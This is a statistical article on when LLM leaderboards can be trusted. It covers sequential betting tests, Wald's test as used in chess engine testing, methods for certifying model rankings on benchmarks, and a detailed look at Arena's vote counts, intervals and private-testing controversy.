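| Vote | Winner | Bettor's money |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1.20 |
| 2 | A | 1.44 |
| 3 | B | 1.15 |
| 4 | A | 1.38 |
| 5 | A | 1.66 |
| 6 | A | 1.99 |
| 7 | B | 1.59 |
| 8 | A | 1.91 |

A leads six votes to two, but the bettor has not yet doubled the starting money. If A wins 60% of the votes from then on, the bettor will need about 125 votes in total to reach 20 times the starting money.

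A second bettor backs B, since nobody knows beforehand which model is better. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues use these bets inside a sorting algorithm and stop when either bettor's wealth reaches 1/α. If one model is better, only the bettor backing the other model can cause an error, so a threshold of 20 is enough for a 5% error rate. If the models may be exactly tied, either bettor can cause an error, and the threshold has to be 2/α, or 40.

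### How much to stake

The 5% guarantee holds for any stake chosen before the vote, but the speed depends heavily on the stake. Money grows fastest on average when λ = 2p − 1, where p is A's true chance of winning. That is 2.9% of the money for a 10-point gap and 28% for a 100-point gap. The table shows roughly how many votes a bettor needs to reach 40:

| True gap | Staking 2.9% each time | Staking 28% each time |
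|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 8,900 votes | almost never |
| 100 points | 480 votes | 93 votes |

A bettor who stakes 28% of their money on each vote for a model that is only 10 points better goes broke, even though they picked the better model. Their money halves about every 21 votes, because a loss shrinks it by a larger factor than a win grows it, and wins are only slightly more frequent than losses.

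With the ideal stake, the counts are close to those of the fixed-size test in the theory section (9,500 and 100 votes), which misses the better model in a fifth of runs. But choosing the ideal stake requires knowing the gap. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues estimate it from the win rate so far. Khosravi and Huo average the money of five bettors who always stake 3%, 6%, 12%, 25% and 50% respectively. The average is at least a fifth of what the best of the five has, and making up that factor of five takes at most about 40 extra votes at a gap of 100 points.

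In one simulation, six models had accuracies from 50% to 60%. After 20,000 questions, a fixed stake of 25% had established the order of only 7 of the 15 pairs, while the average of five bettors had established 14. But for votes without ties, even a 3% stake is too high when the gap is below about 5 Elo points, so all five bettors lose money in the long run. A pair 2 points apart would probably never be decided without smaller stakes.

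### Wald's test and chess engines

Abraham Wald developed the sequential probability ratio test in the 1940s. It compares two specific hypotheses, for example that A is no better than B and that A is 10 points better. After each vote, the tester multiplies a running total by the probability of that result if A is 10 points better, divided by its probability if the models are equal. A win for A multiplies the total by 1.029 and a loss by 0.971, the same factors as for the bettor who stakes 2.9%.

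Wald also added a lower limit, so the test can end with the conclusion that A is no better. For error rates of 5% in both directions, the limits are 19 and 1/19. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average when either hypothesis is true.

When the true gap is 0 or 10 points, the test takes about 6,400 votes on average, compared with 13,100 for a fixed-size test with the same error rates. It is slowest at 5 points, halfway between, where it averages about 10,500 votes and a single run can need more votes than the fixed-size test. At a true gap of 50 points, it ends after about 800 votes.

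Chess engine developers use this test to decide whether a change makes their program stronger. According to *Fishtest Mathematics*, Stockfish's testing system runs a generalised version that estimates unknown quantities from the games. Testers usually add logarithms instead of multiplying, so the upper limit becomes ln 19, or 2.94. Delorme's *sprt tourney manager* describes a tournament program that uses the same limit by default. The Chessprogramming wiki lists a thread that Kai Laskos started in August 2013 about the false positives that result from stopping informally, as soon as one engine looks likely to be stronger.

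The result of a sequential test depends on exactly how its two hypotheses are defined. The forum thread *Getting SPRT right* compares two testing programs, Fishtest and cutechess, on the same record of 716 wins, 591 losses and 2,163 draws. Both tested a gain of 6 points against no gain, but Fishtest gave a log ratio of 2.99, just over the limit, and cutechess gave 4.37. The results probably differ because the programs measured the 6 points on different scales. On the scale Fishtest used at the time, 6 points at this rate of draws equal about 3.7 ordinary Elo points. Repeating the calculation with 3.7 and 6 ordinary Elo points reproduces the two results almost exactly. The record corresponds to a lead of about 12.5 Elo points, so it is stronger evidence for a 6-point gain than for a 3.7-point one.

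The hypotheses also have to suit the expected gap. Gary Linscott explains in *sprt and margin of error* that Fishtest's settings are meant for small improvements, and that someone testing a change worth 60 or 70 points would choose others. A test designed for small gaps takes more votes than necessary to detect a large one. In the table of stakes, for example, a bettor who stakes 2.9% needs five times as many votes as necessary to detect a 100-point gap.

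Wald's test can be used to decide which of two models is better, but it does not give a good estimate of the gap between them. When a test stops early because one model is ahead, the recorded lead tends to be too large, so a leaderboard that stops this way should not publish that lead as the model's true advantage.

### From pairs to ranks

A ranking of M models needs M(M − 1) bettors, one for each claim that one model is better than another. The simplest correction for this many claims raises the threshold from 1/α to M(M − 1)/α. For 50 models and α = 0.05, the threshold rises from 20 to 49,000. Because a bettor's money grows exponentially with the number of votes, the number of votes needed grows with the logarithm of the threshold. The higher threshold therefore takes about 3.6 times as many votes per pair. Going from 50 models to 395 adds another 38%.

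Once a bettor passes the threshold, the claim is permanently certified. The certified claims then give each model's rank interval, as with fixed-size tests. The table shows the earlier four-model example (1520, 1500, 1498 and 1400) as votes accumulate evenly on all six pairs. The threshold is 240, and the counts assume ideal stakes and average luck.

| Votes per pair | New certified claims | Rank intervals, from 1520 to 1400 |
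|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 1–4, 1–4, 1–4, 1–4 |
| about 100 | 1520 beats 1400 | 1–3, 1–4, 1–4, 2–4 |
| about 140 | 1500 and 1498 beat 1400 | 1–3, 1–3, 1–3, 4 |
| about 2,700 | 1520 beats 1498 | 1–2, 1–3, 2–3, 4 |
| about 3,300 | 1520 beats 1500 | 1, 2–3, 2–3, 4 |
| about 331,000 | 1500 beats 1498 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |

An operator who wants to identify only the top three can stop at 140 votes per pair, and one who wants to identify the winner can stop at 3,300. Neither has to choose the question beforehand, because the statements in the table are all true at once with 95% confidence.

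Tiers need more care, because two models can be in different tiers before the votes have shown that either is better. Between about 2,700 and 3,300 votes per pair, the votes show that the 1520 model is better than the 1498 model, but not yet that it is better than the 1500 model. Khosravi and Huo's rule then puts the 1500 model in the top tier and the 1498 model in the next one. The tier number guarantees only that a model in tier s has a true rank of s or worse.

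Khosravi and Huo also have an exact version that starts with every possible ordering of the models, including ties. For each ordering, it averages the money of all the bettors who should not get rich if that ordering is true. It removes the ordering when the average reaches 20, and reports only what the remaining orderings have in common. The threshold can stay at 20 because only one ordering is true, and the report can be false only if that ordering has been removed. Averaging also keeps the guarantee when the bets depend on one another, as they do when all models answer the same questions.

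The gain over the simple correction is small because averaging dilutes a few strong results among many weak ones. With six simulated models, the exact version certified about 7% more pairs after 500 questions and at most 3% more after 4,000. The exact version also becomes hard to compute as models are added, because three models have 13 possible orderings but eight have 545,835. For longer lists, Khosravi and Huo mostly use a shortcut that gives nearly the same results as the simple correction.

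### Votes and shared test questions

The bets work for both human votes and benchmark scores, but each published method handles only one. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Online Ranking of Large Language Models* (Gu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) covers votes with SERPANT, which appeared in the replays. SERPANT keeps a pair of bettors for every pair of models and applies the simple correction. A tournament-like rule uses past results to pick the next comparison. This doesn't bias the evidence, because a bettor's money changes only when its pair of models is compared, and the bet is fair whenever that happens.

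If A has beaten B and B has beaten C, SERPANT also ranks A above C. This step assumes that voters' preferences contain no cycles, an assumption the individual tests do not need.

In the replay, SERPANT decided none of the LMArena pairs with as many votes as adaptive quicksort used, because that was only about nine votes per pair. With 46 models the threshold is 41,400. A bettor can at most double the money on each vote, so a pair needs at least 16 votes to reach the threshold, even if they all go the same way. Even all the stored votes, about 91 per pair, would typically certify only pairs at least 180 points apart. Unlike a Bradley–Terry fit, the tests use only direct votes between two models. They therefore don't depend on the Bradley–Terry formula, but they can decide few pairs on a leaderboard with many models and few votes per pair.

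Khosravi and Huo's method is for benchmarks, where every model answers the same questions and gets a score between 0 and 1 on each. It does not apply to votes. Shared questions make comparisons more precise because a hard question lowers both models' scores, so its difficulty cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other. In one simulation with 4,000 questions, two models differed by 7.5 percentage points. Certifying the better one typically took 28% of the questions when the models' answers were independent, but 9% when they mostly failed on the same questions.

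The order of the questions also matters. Suppose A wins the first 100 questions of a benchmark and B wins the last 100. The models are equal overall, but a bettor who stakes 20% of their money on A each time passes 20 after 17 questions. Khosravi and Huo avoid this by shuffling the questions before the evaluation. In simulations, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (*Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes*, 2026) found that question-by-question tests can certify false winners when models have different strengths on different questions, or when the questions belong to one long dialogue.

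Another source of noise is that a model's answers vary from one run to the next. One method deals with this by repeating the whole benchmark and letting the bettors' stakes depend only on how much each part counts towards the average. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, nine of the 20 single-run rankings differed from the ranking over all 20 runs, always among three closely matched models. The method certified 41 of the 45 pairs of models after two complete runs.

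Leaderboard operators can't randomise the order in which visitors vote. If admirers of one model arrive together after a launch, the early votes may favour it even though visitors overall have no preference. An anytime-valid test protects against false positives from checking the results repeatedly, but it still assumes that two evenly matched models are equally likely to win the next vote, whatever the earlier votes were.

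### Results on real benchmarks

Khosravi and Huo tested their method on recorded answers from 395 models on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard. They revealed the questions in random order, checked the results after every 1% of the benchmark, and repeated this with 50 different orders. In the table, "Certified" is the share of model pairs whose order on the full benchmark the method had established halfway through. The last column shows the share of all answers needed to identify the top three models.

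| Benchmark | Questions | Certified, top 20 models | Certified, all 395 models | Answers needed for top-3 status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14,042 | 50% | 86% | 6.2% |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 49% | 77% | 15.2% |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 22% | 78% | 16.7% |
| WinoGrande | 1,267 | 2% | 26% | 47.3% |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,172 | 0% | 48% | 36.9% |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 17% | 55% | 27.3% |

On MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, half of the order among the top 20 models was certain after 7,000 questions, and they formed only three tiers. On ARC-Challenge, 586 questions gave practically no information about the order of the leaders. Ranking all 395 models looks easier because most pairs in a long list are far apart.

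Only one of the 900 runs with groups of eight or 20 models contained a false report, and none of the 300 runs with all 395 models did.

These results concern the order on the complete benchmark, not on new questions. Near the end of the benchmark, too few questions remain to reverse many of the gaps, so the method certifies nearly all of the order. A vote leaderboard has no fixed end, so these late gains do not carry over to it.

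### Retiring models early

The 6.2% figure for MMLU depends on dropping each model as soon as its top-3 status is certain. Most of the 395 models are clearly outside the top three and drop out almost immediately. Determining top-3 status for the best 20 alone takes 31% of their answers, since all of them are close to the boundary. The full run of 395 models still needs about four times as many answers in total, roughly 344,000 compared with 87,000.

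On the four smaller benchmarks, a few models stayed undecided to the end, from about two on WinoGrande and ARC-Challenge to nine on TruthfulQA.

Dropping a model freezes the money of every bettor involved with it at its current value. This is safe because the decision to stop depends only on past results, and leaving a fair game early can't make it profitable. Freezing the money at its highest past value would not be safe, because it would let the bettor choose the best moment to leave in hindsight.

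In a simulation with 20 models and 5,000 questions, identifying the top 3 took 22% of all answers when collection stopped for each model as soon as its top-3 status was settled. It took 84% when collection continued for every model until all of them were settled. Stopping models individually took between 21% and 24% for any top k from 2 to 16, because the number of answers needed depends mainly on the models next to the cutoff. Confirming the full order of the 20 models took 90%, so stopping early saved little.

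In Khosravi and Huo's method, a retired model cannot return, and every remaining model has to answer every question. Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Model Evaluation with Selective Queries*, relax both rules. They keep one account for each possible top-k set and direct the account's bets at the comparisons that would prove that set wrong. Suppose three models average 0.80, 0.51 and 0.49 so far, and the claim to test is that the first and third are the top two. The next bet then compares only the second with the third, and the first need not answer. A model can return if its position becomes doubtful again.

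On the same six benchmarks, with 15 models at a time, this approach needed 35% to 38% fewer answers than Khosravi and Huo's method with retirement to find the top five. Checking only whether one particular model belonged to the top k saved 46% to 68% of answers. This check still needs few answers when two other models are tied at the boundary, so it suits a developer who wants to know only where a new model stands.

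### The price of looking at any time

A method that allows stopping at any time has somewhat less statistical power, mainly early on. A quarter of the way through the benchmarks, the best fixed-size methods had certified up to eight percentage points more of the top-20 pairs than Khosravi and Huo's method. With all 395 models, the largest gap was on TruthfulQA, where a fixed-size method had certified 35% of pairs and theirs 19%. By halfway, their method matched or beat the best fixed-size method for the top 20 on five of the six benchmarks and was four percentage points behind on TruthfulQA. A fixed-size test is therefore better for an operator who will check the results only once, early on, and stop regardless of the outcome.

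Operators who can plan when to check the results can use a compromise from clinical trials, Stuart Pocock's 1977 design, which applies the same stricter limit at every planned check. With ten checks of a single pair, the estimated difference must exceed 2.56 standard errors instead of 1.96. In Khosravi and Huo's simulation of 20 models, a version of this design without a correction for the number of pairs determined whether each model was in the top 3 in only 56% of runs, compared with 99% for their method with about the same amount of evaluation. Part of that difference arises because only their method accounted for the benchmark being finite.

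Score intervals can also be built to stay valid however often they are checked, and are then called a confidence sequence. For votes between models of similar strength, Herbert Robbins's 1970 construction is at best about 1.55 times as wide as the usual interval, or ±1,055/√n points instead of ±681/√n. At 1,000 votes that is ±33 points rather than ±22, and matching the usual width takes about 2.4 times as many votes. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) studies confidence sequences for one model's benchmark score. In its synthetic tests, choosing questions uniformly at random sometimes worked better than choosing them adaptively.

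Live leaderboards add new models over time, but Khosravi and Huo's guarantee covers only a list of models fixed before the evaluation starts. They suggest reserving part of the allowed error for models added later. This requires moderately more votes. On a list of 50 models, cutting a pair's share of the allowed error to a tenth of its original size raises the votes that pair needs by about 21%.

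A sequential test may also never reach a verdict, for instance if two models are tied. The operator can then stop when the money or time runs out, because the guarantee still holds, and should report the pair as undecided. A test can end undecided even when one competitor is visibly ahead. In *Deadline-Valid Replay*, Rui Gao compared several ways of running a model under a time limit. Some had higher average results than others, but the largest final e-value was 3.675, far below the 20 needed to name a winner.

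## What live leaderboards show

On a live leaderboard, voting never ends, the list of models keeps changing, and nobody knows the true ranking. Outsiders can check only the published scores, intervals and vote counts. As of 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) reported 9,241,799 votes on 427 models for its main text board. Arena has also released the history of its boards since May 2023 as a public dataset, so anyone can trace how a model reached its position.

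### When a model gets a rank

The site's policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), dates in its current form from 30 April 2026. Arena adds a publicly available model to the blind battles and collects votes until its rating "stabilizes", which takes at least 1,000 votes and typically more. Then it lists the model. Once a test of a public model has begun, neither side can call it off. The policy doesn't define "stabilizes" or set a maximum interval, so 1,000 votes is the only number it gives for when a rating is ready to be listed. (Waiting until a rating looks steady also has the problem of repeated inspection from the previous section.)

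By the ±681/√n rule, 1,000 votes give an interval of about ±22 points, which is too wide to separate closely rated models. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese technology site's weekly report on Arena, lists the models in 7th to 10th place on the text board at 1503, 1503, 1503 and 1501 for the week ending 22 November. A newcomer rated 1503 ± 22 could have a true score anywhere from 1481 to 1525. In mid-November, those scores spanned ranks from just below first place to about 30th.

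Most new models enter the text board with more votes than the minimum. Gemini 4 Neon had 5,555 that week and Claude Fable 5.2 had 5,216, and both had intervals of ±9. On the web development board, which gets fewer votes, the new models had between 1,797 and 2,909.

Boards for single languages and topics have far fewer votes. In December 2025, the French board of LMArena's *Text Arena* (2025) ranked a Baidu model first with 179 votes and an interval of ±47 points. The model led by one point, and its listed range of possible ranks ran from 1st to 38th.

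Arena marks a model's score as preliminary when the developer has tested the model anonymously before release, and keeps the mark until the model has "enough fresh votes" from after the release. Gemini 3.8 Flash's score was marked preliminary in early September, when it was 1494 ± 9 with 5,125 votes. By mid-November it was 1497 ± 4 with 62,675 votes, so in this case the early score was close to the later one.

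### Raw rank and rank spread

Each model on the board has a raw rank, which is simply its place when the models are sorted by score. Arena also publishes a rank spread, calculated from the 95% score intervals:

best rank = 1 + number of models whose lower limit is above this model's upper limit

worst rank = 1 + number of other models whose upper limit is above this model's lower limit

Claude Fable 5, for example, was fifth on the mid-November board with a score of 1504 ± 4, an interval from 1500 to 1508. Two models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, had lower limits above 1508, so its best rank was 3. Nine other models, including those two, had upper limits above 1500, so its worst rank was 10. This range of 3–10 matches the one Arena published.

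Each of the 421 models on that board had a rank spread covering more than one place. The leader's spread was 1–3, while Kimi K3.1 Pro, in 24th place with 3,995 votes, had a spread of 9–50.

The rule is strict when comparing two models, because it requires that their intervals not overlap instead of testing the gap between their scores directly. Argon, at 1522 ± 5, was 11 points ahead of Muse Wonder, at 1511 ± 6. The interval for that gap is about ±8, so Argon is better by a direct test, but its rank spread of 1–3 still allows for Muse Wonder to be ahead.

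Arena calls two models tied if their rank spreads overlap, and this advice is worse than the spreads themselves. Argon's spread was 1–3 and Claude Opus 4.7's was 3–14, so they count as tied, although Argon was 21 points ahead and there was a 12-point gap between their score intervals. Neuhof and Benjamini found the same effect in older Arena votes. To compare two particular models, a reader should ignore the rank spreads and use the scores and their intervals.

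### Published intervals and the simple rule

In the first week of September, IT之家 listed Claude Fable 5 at ±5 with 27,189 votes and Claude Opus 4.6 at ±4 with 72,099. The ±681/√n rule predicts about ±4.1 and ±2.5. With fewer votes, the rule errs slightly in the other direction. A copy of the October boards, filed under the name of Arena's founding organisation, LMSYS, gives the limits to one decimal place, which allows a closer comparison:

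| Model | Votes | ±681/√n | Corrected for ties | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 4,403 | ±10.3 | ±9.0 | ±9.4 |
| Muse Wonder | 6,001 | ±8.8 | ±7.7 | ±8.1 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 10,083 | ±6.8 | ±5.9 | ±6.6 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 16,343 | ±5.3 | ±4.6 | ±5.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 44,253 | ±3.2 | ±2.8 | ±4.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 64,096 | ±2.7 | ±2.3 | ±3.9 |

Arena also publishes a version of the text board without ties. Claude Fable 5 has 34,368 votes there instead of 45,469, so about 24% of its votes were ties. Correcting for these ties with the formula from the first section changes ±681/√n to about ±594/√n.

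The published intervals are wider than the corrected rule predicts in every row. The excess looks like a second error of about ±3 points that hardly shrinks as a model gains votes. For Claude Fable 5, combining the rule's ±2.8 with a second error of ±3.1 gives the published ±4.2, since independent errors combine by their squares (√(2.8² + 3.1²) ≈ 4.2). This second error barely matters at 4,000 votes, but at 64,000 it is larger than the error from the model's own votes.

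The most likely cause is reweighting. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), since July 2025 the fit has weighted each battle in inverse proportion to how often such battles appear, so that heavily sampled models don't dominate. Arena acknowledges that this widens the intervals. If a model has 9,000 votes against one opponent and 1,000 against another, and the weights make the two opponents count equally, the 10,000 votes carry only as much information as 3,600 evenly spread ones. The interval grows from ±6.8 to ±11.4. Additional votes for a model therefore add little if they mostly repeat already common pairings.

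The fit also has to estimate more than the scores, because it corrects for the length and formatting of answers and, since May 2026, for two further biases described below. Errors in opponents' scores widen the intervals a little too. The published figures aren't enough to tell how much each cause contributes. An interval of ±3 is not a fixed minimum, since three lower-ranked models with 125,000 to 154,000 votes each have ±2, close to what the simple rule gives. But the model with the most votes, 194,909, has ±3, where the rule gives ±1.5.

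The intervals probably also leave out error from the repeat voters mentioned in the first section. In the votes from 2025 that LMArena released, one session contained 118 votes. The changelog describes adjusting the intervals for the weights but not for repeat voters.

### Where the votes go

Arena's text leaderboard gained 50,263 votes between 18 and 22 November, or about 12,600 a day, according to the totals on its pages. In early 2024 the site collected 1,000 to 2,000 a day. But the leaderboard also lists more models now. Each vote compares two models, so 12,600 votes a day spread evenly across 427 models would give each about 59, no more than each got in 2024.

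Arena doesn't split votes evenly among models. Under the April policy, public models usually have equal chances of appearing, but Arena may show new and leading ones more often. The vote counts confirm that some models get more votes than others. In the week to 22 November, Argon gained 6,414 votes and Muse Wonder 3,462. This is sensible for deciding the top of the list, since extra votes on models certain to finish 200th would add no useful information.

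The leader, Gemini 4 Carbon, is the exception. It entered in first place on 28 October with 4,403 votes. IT之家 listed it with 4,273 in mid-November and 4,262 a week later. The total can fall because Arena's filters remove old votes, but the drop also means that hardly any new votes had come in for nearly four weeks. Carbon's score went from 1528 to 1526 to 1527 over that time, so it looked stable on the weekly boards because it was getting so few votes.

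First place was therefore still undecided on 22 November. Carbon led Argon by 7 points, with intervals of ±10 and ±5, so the gap had an interval of about ±11 and Carbon had roughly a nine-in-ten chance of being the better model. More votes for Argon alone can't settle the order, because while Carbon stays at ±10, the gap's interval can't shrink below that, and the lead is only 7. If the 7-point gap is real, Carbon would need about 20,000 votes to confirm it, which would take under three weeks at Argon's rate.

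Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 also lost a few votes that week. All three have newer versions in their series, which is one of the policy's grounds for retiring a model from battles. A retired model stays on the list, but its score gets no more precise. No model on the board has the roughly 232,000 votes that the direct test requires for a 2-point gap, so if Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 really are 2 points apart, their order will probably never be settled.

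Reweighting can correct for pairs of models that were compared too often or too rarely, but it can't supply votes between a retired model and one released after its retirement. For those pairs, the leaderboard relies entirely on the Bradley–Terry formula and chains of common opponents. Arena's claim that reweighting keeps the scores unbiased however it chooses the pairs is therefore true only within limits.

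### Why positions move

From September to November the leading models changed places every few weeks, while their scores hardly moved.

| Model | 6 September | 22 October | 15 November | 22 November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | – | 1st, 1517 | 2nd, 1522 | 2nd, 1520 |
| Muse Wonder | – | 3rd, 1509 | 3rd, 1511 | 4th, 1511 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1st, 1507 | 4th, 1503 | 5th, 1504 | 6th, 1504 |
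| Claude Fable 5.1 | 3rd, 1504 | 5th, 1503 | 7th, 1502 | 9th, 1503 |

Claude Fable 5 dropped from first place to sixth while losing 3 points. All five models above it joined the board after 6 September, so no model that was already listed overtook it. According to 杨 (2026), in *Gemini 4 系列包揽 Arena 文本榜前三*, Claude Opus 5.5 took first place on 27 September with 1509 points, Argon took it four days later with 1525, and Carbon took it at the end of October. Each was a new entrant when it took the lead.

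In the last week in the table, the eight models that led the board on 15 November again kept their relative order through 22 November, while two newcomers entered at third and seventh. Rank changes caused by newcomers don't show whether the older scores had converged. To check that, a reader can remove the newcomers from both lists and compare the order of the remaining models.

What remains is partly sampling noise, and its size is easy to estimate. The newer score still contains the older votes, so if a model had n₁ votes and now has n₂, its score typically changes by about

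347 × √(1/n₁ − 1/n₂) points

Kimi K3.1 Pro went from 3,995 to 6,658 votes in that week. The formula gives 3.5 points for that increase. The model's score fell by 3 points and its rank fell five places, from 24th to 29th. The newcomers account for two of those places, and chance can account for the other three.

Closely matched models also swap back and forth. On 15 November, Gemini 3.8 Flash was one place ahead of Muse Spark 1.3. Three days later Arena (2026) listed them in reverse order, and by 22 November Flash was ahead again. Their scores never differed by more than about a point. Sources disagree even about the last week of the table. IT之家's report lists Claude Fable 5.2 seventh and Claude Opus 4.6 eighth, while Arena's own page of 22 November has them in the opposite order.

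New models near the top mostly lost a few points after their debut. Argon went from 1525 to 1520, Muse Wonder from 1513 to 1511, Claude Opus 5.5 from 1509 to 1506, and Gemini 4 Neon from 1518 to 1512 within four days. Some decline is to be expected, because a model that enters near the top is more likely to have had good luck than bad. Four models are too few to measure the effect, and all of these changes are within the models' intervals. (Neon's label also changed from "High" to "xHigh" in those four days, so its setting may have changed as well.)

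Sampling noise alone doesn't explain the moves on the web-development board. GPT-6 Astra entered in early September at 1797 with 1,199 votes, and by mid-November it had 8,470 votes and a score of 1764. Claude Fable 5.1 fell from 1762 to 1742 as its votes rose from 2,275 to 9,800. The formula gives typical changes of 9 and 6 points, but the actual changes were 33 and 20. The changelog records no new scoring method for this board between early September and 26 October. New opponents may be responsible, because when no single number describes a model's strength, its fitted score depends on which opponents it faces, as Plomecka and colleagues found with games. Or people who voted in the first days after launch may have had different tastes or tasks from later voters. We can't tell from the public figures which explanation is right.

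Leads on that board should be read with the same caution. In mid-November, IT之家 called Claude Fable 5.2's 23-point lead over Claude Opus 5.5 a clear advantage. The intervals on their scores were ±21 and ±12, so the gap was uncertain by about ±24 points. A week later, the lead had fallen to 5 points.

### Changes to the method and the voters

Arena has also changed which votes count. In July 2025 it strengthened two filters. One is for repeated prompts and removes about 10% of submitted votes. The other is for attempts to make a model reveal its name and affects less than 4%. That September Arena began to exclude people with statistically odd voting patterns. In January 2026 it rebuilt its data pipeline and applied the filters more consistently. It reported minimal changes in rank, but warned of larger swings for models and boards with few votes.

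Vote counts from before and after August 2025 aren't comparable. Since then, a model's displayed total has included battles against models that are no longer on the list. Arena had always used those votes to fit its ratings, so the totals jumped without any gain in precision.

Arena had been turning 10% of its direct chats, in which a visitor talks to a chosen model, into battles between two random models, and in May 2026 it began counting those votes on its leaderboards. This brings in more votes per day and narrows the intervals faster. But the prompts in these battles are longer, harder and more often about coding, and the context includes the earlier conversation. Arena found that voters in these battles favoured the answer on the left, and that models did better when the earlier replies came from the same company's model. It corrects for both effects when fitting the scores. The true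 ranking depends on the voters and prompts, so a leaderboard that changes its mix of prompts starts converging on a somewhat different order.

In July 2026 Arena changed the mix of votes behind Claude Fable 5's scores on four boards (code, vision, documents and search) by counting only votes from 1 July onwards. In May it had updated the score of gpt-image-2, an image generator, and explained that the new score reflected its full user base.

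### Private variants, unequal sampling and retirement

*The Leaderboard Illusion* is the most detailed outside criticism of Arena. It covers about 2 million battles and 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. Several of its authors work for Cohere, an AI company with models on the board, as the paper discloses. Arena published a reply to the paper's main points.

Private testing is the paper's most relevant point for convergence. Arena lets developers test unreleased models under anonymous labels and withdraw any they don't want to publish. According to the paper, Meta tested 27 private variants in the run-up to releasing Llama 4. If a developer tests many variants and releases the one with the highest score, that score will be too high on average. This is true even if all the variants are equally good, because the winner is probably the one with the luckiest votes.

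Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice under different names to show that luck alone can separate scores. Arena objects that the paper left out the intervals, and gives the scores as 1069 ± 27 and 1054, with limits 18 points away on one side and 22 on the other. Arena is right that the two scores are compatible, since the 15-point gap between them has an interval of about ±34. But the criticism depends on scores being noisy, so this doesn't answer it. With intervals this wide, the higher of two scores for the same model is on average about 7 points above the model's true score.

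The two sides disagree about how large the effect is with many variants. Arena attributes the claim of 100 points or more to a simulation with an arbitrarily chosen spread, and puts the real gain at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The simple rule supports Arena's figure. The top score among 50 equally good models is on average 2.25 standard errors too high. That is about 12 points if each model has 3,000 votes and a quarter of them are ties, and about 21 points if each has 1,000 votes, the minimum under the current policy.

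Scores were so close in mid-November that eleven more points would have lifted the model in 13th place, at 1493, level with the one in fifth.

Arena adds that the bias "quickly goes to zero" as new votes come in, but the speed depends on whether the old votes stay in the fit. If they do, as Arena's wording implies, 3,000 new votes halve the bias from 11 points to 5.5, and reducing it to 1 point takes 30,000. For comparison, Claude Fable 5.1 had 22,408 votes after nearly three months on the text board. Scoring a model only on votes cast after its release would remove the bias immediately but widen its interval for the first few weeks.

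Arena's other defence is that a developer who tests many variants finds better ones, and that a good benchmark should help with this. This is reasonable when the variants differ a lot, because most of the winner's lead is then real, but when they are nearly the same, most of the lead is due to luck.

On sampling, the paper found that models from OpenAI or Google appeared in up to 34% of a day's battles, ten times the highest rate for Allen AI, a non-profit institute. With ten times as many votes, a model's interval is about a third as wide after the same number of days. The paper recommended returning to the adaptive rule from Arena's 2024 paper, which favours pairs with few votes or variable results. Arena replied that it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to give visitors a better experience, and that the largest companies have many of the best models. Both accounts can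 be true, but for the ranking, uncertainty about a model's position is a better reason to give it extra votes than its rank is. In November, the leader was among the models that got no extra votes.

The two sides also quote different shares for open models, 8.8% in the claim that Arena disputes and 40.9% in Arena's own count. Most of the difference comes from how "open" is defined. In the paper, fully open-source models account for 8.9% of the data and models with public weights account for another 29.7%, for a total of 38.6%.

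The criticism of how Arena retired models had more effect. Arena had almost stopped showing 205 models to voters without announcing it, and 64% of them were open. It promised to mark retired models clearly, and under the 2026 policy it publicly lists every model it has removed from battles.

The rules on private testing have changed less. In *Celebrating Community Impact*, LMArena counted more than 300 pre-release tests alongside some 400 public models. The paper had recommended banning the withdrawal of scores and limiting developers to, for example, three variants at a time. The 2026 policy does neither and lets every developer test several variants, subject to Arena's capacity, and withdraw them. Arena counters that these terms are open to all and have been public since March 2024, and that it tested nine unreleased models for Cohere itself in early 2025. Arena also said in its reply that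 it planned to mark scores as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes had come in, if the developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. The current mark applies after any anonymous test, but the policy no longer specifies a number of votes.

### A board with a thousand votes

Few organisers have millions of votes. RSI Arena, an October 2026 comparison of chatbots trained by AI agents, is closer to what a research group can collect. In its first round, Huang and colleagues accepted 1,291 votes over four days, at a conference in San Francisco and online. They based the ratings on 795 of these, leaving out battles in which the models could search the web. Each vote compares two models, so an even spread over eleven models gives about 145 votes per model and an interval of roughly ±50 points after allowing for ties. The second round had 1,096 votes and intervals averaging ±43 points.

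The data were clean for a public vote. Some battles included a deliberately off-topic answer as a check, and voters passed 100 of 102 checks in the first round and 161 of 167 in the second. Careful voting reduces some errors but doesn't make up for a small number of votes.

Between the rounds, the agents retrained their models using the votes from the first. Huang and colleagues measured progress against a fixed reference, NVIDIA's own version of the chatbot, which took part in both rounds. Eight of the ten models narrowed their gap to it, and the median gain was 28 points. Each model's change is calculated from four estimated scores and is uncertain by about ±93 points. Only the largest gain clearly exceeded that. The model trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash went from 207 points behind the reference to 35, and its typical answer grew from 61 tokens (word fragments) to 508.

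Eight of the ten models gained, but this is weaker evidence than eight independent gains would be, because all ten models are measured against the same reference. If the reference scored too high by chance in the first round or too low in the second, all ten would appear to improve. The reference's error across the two rounds is about ±66 points, more than twice the median gain.

Huang and colleagues changed how they paired models as votes came in. They drew pairs uniformly at first, then favoured models with close ratings, and late in the second round gave half the battles to the models in third to fifth place. In an extra round among three of the leaders, the NVIDIA reference won 39 of its 65 battles against the model trained by GPT-6 Astra and lost 18. Without a correction for style, the reference finished first in the second round and ranked above the runner-up in 99.5% of the redrawn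 samples. Correcting the same votes for length and formatting made each of the top two almost equally likely to rank above the other.

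## What more votes cannot settle

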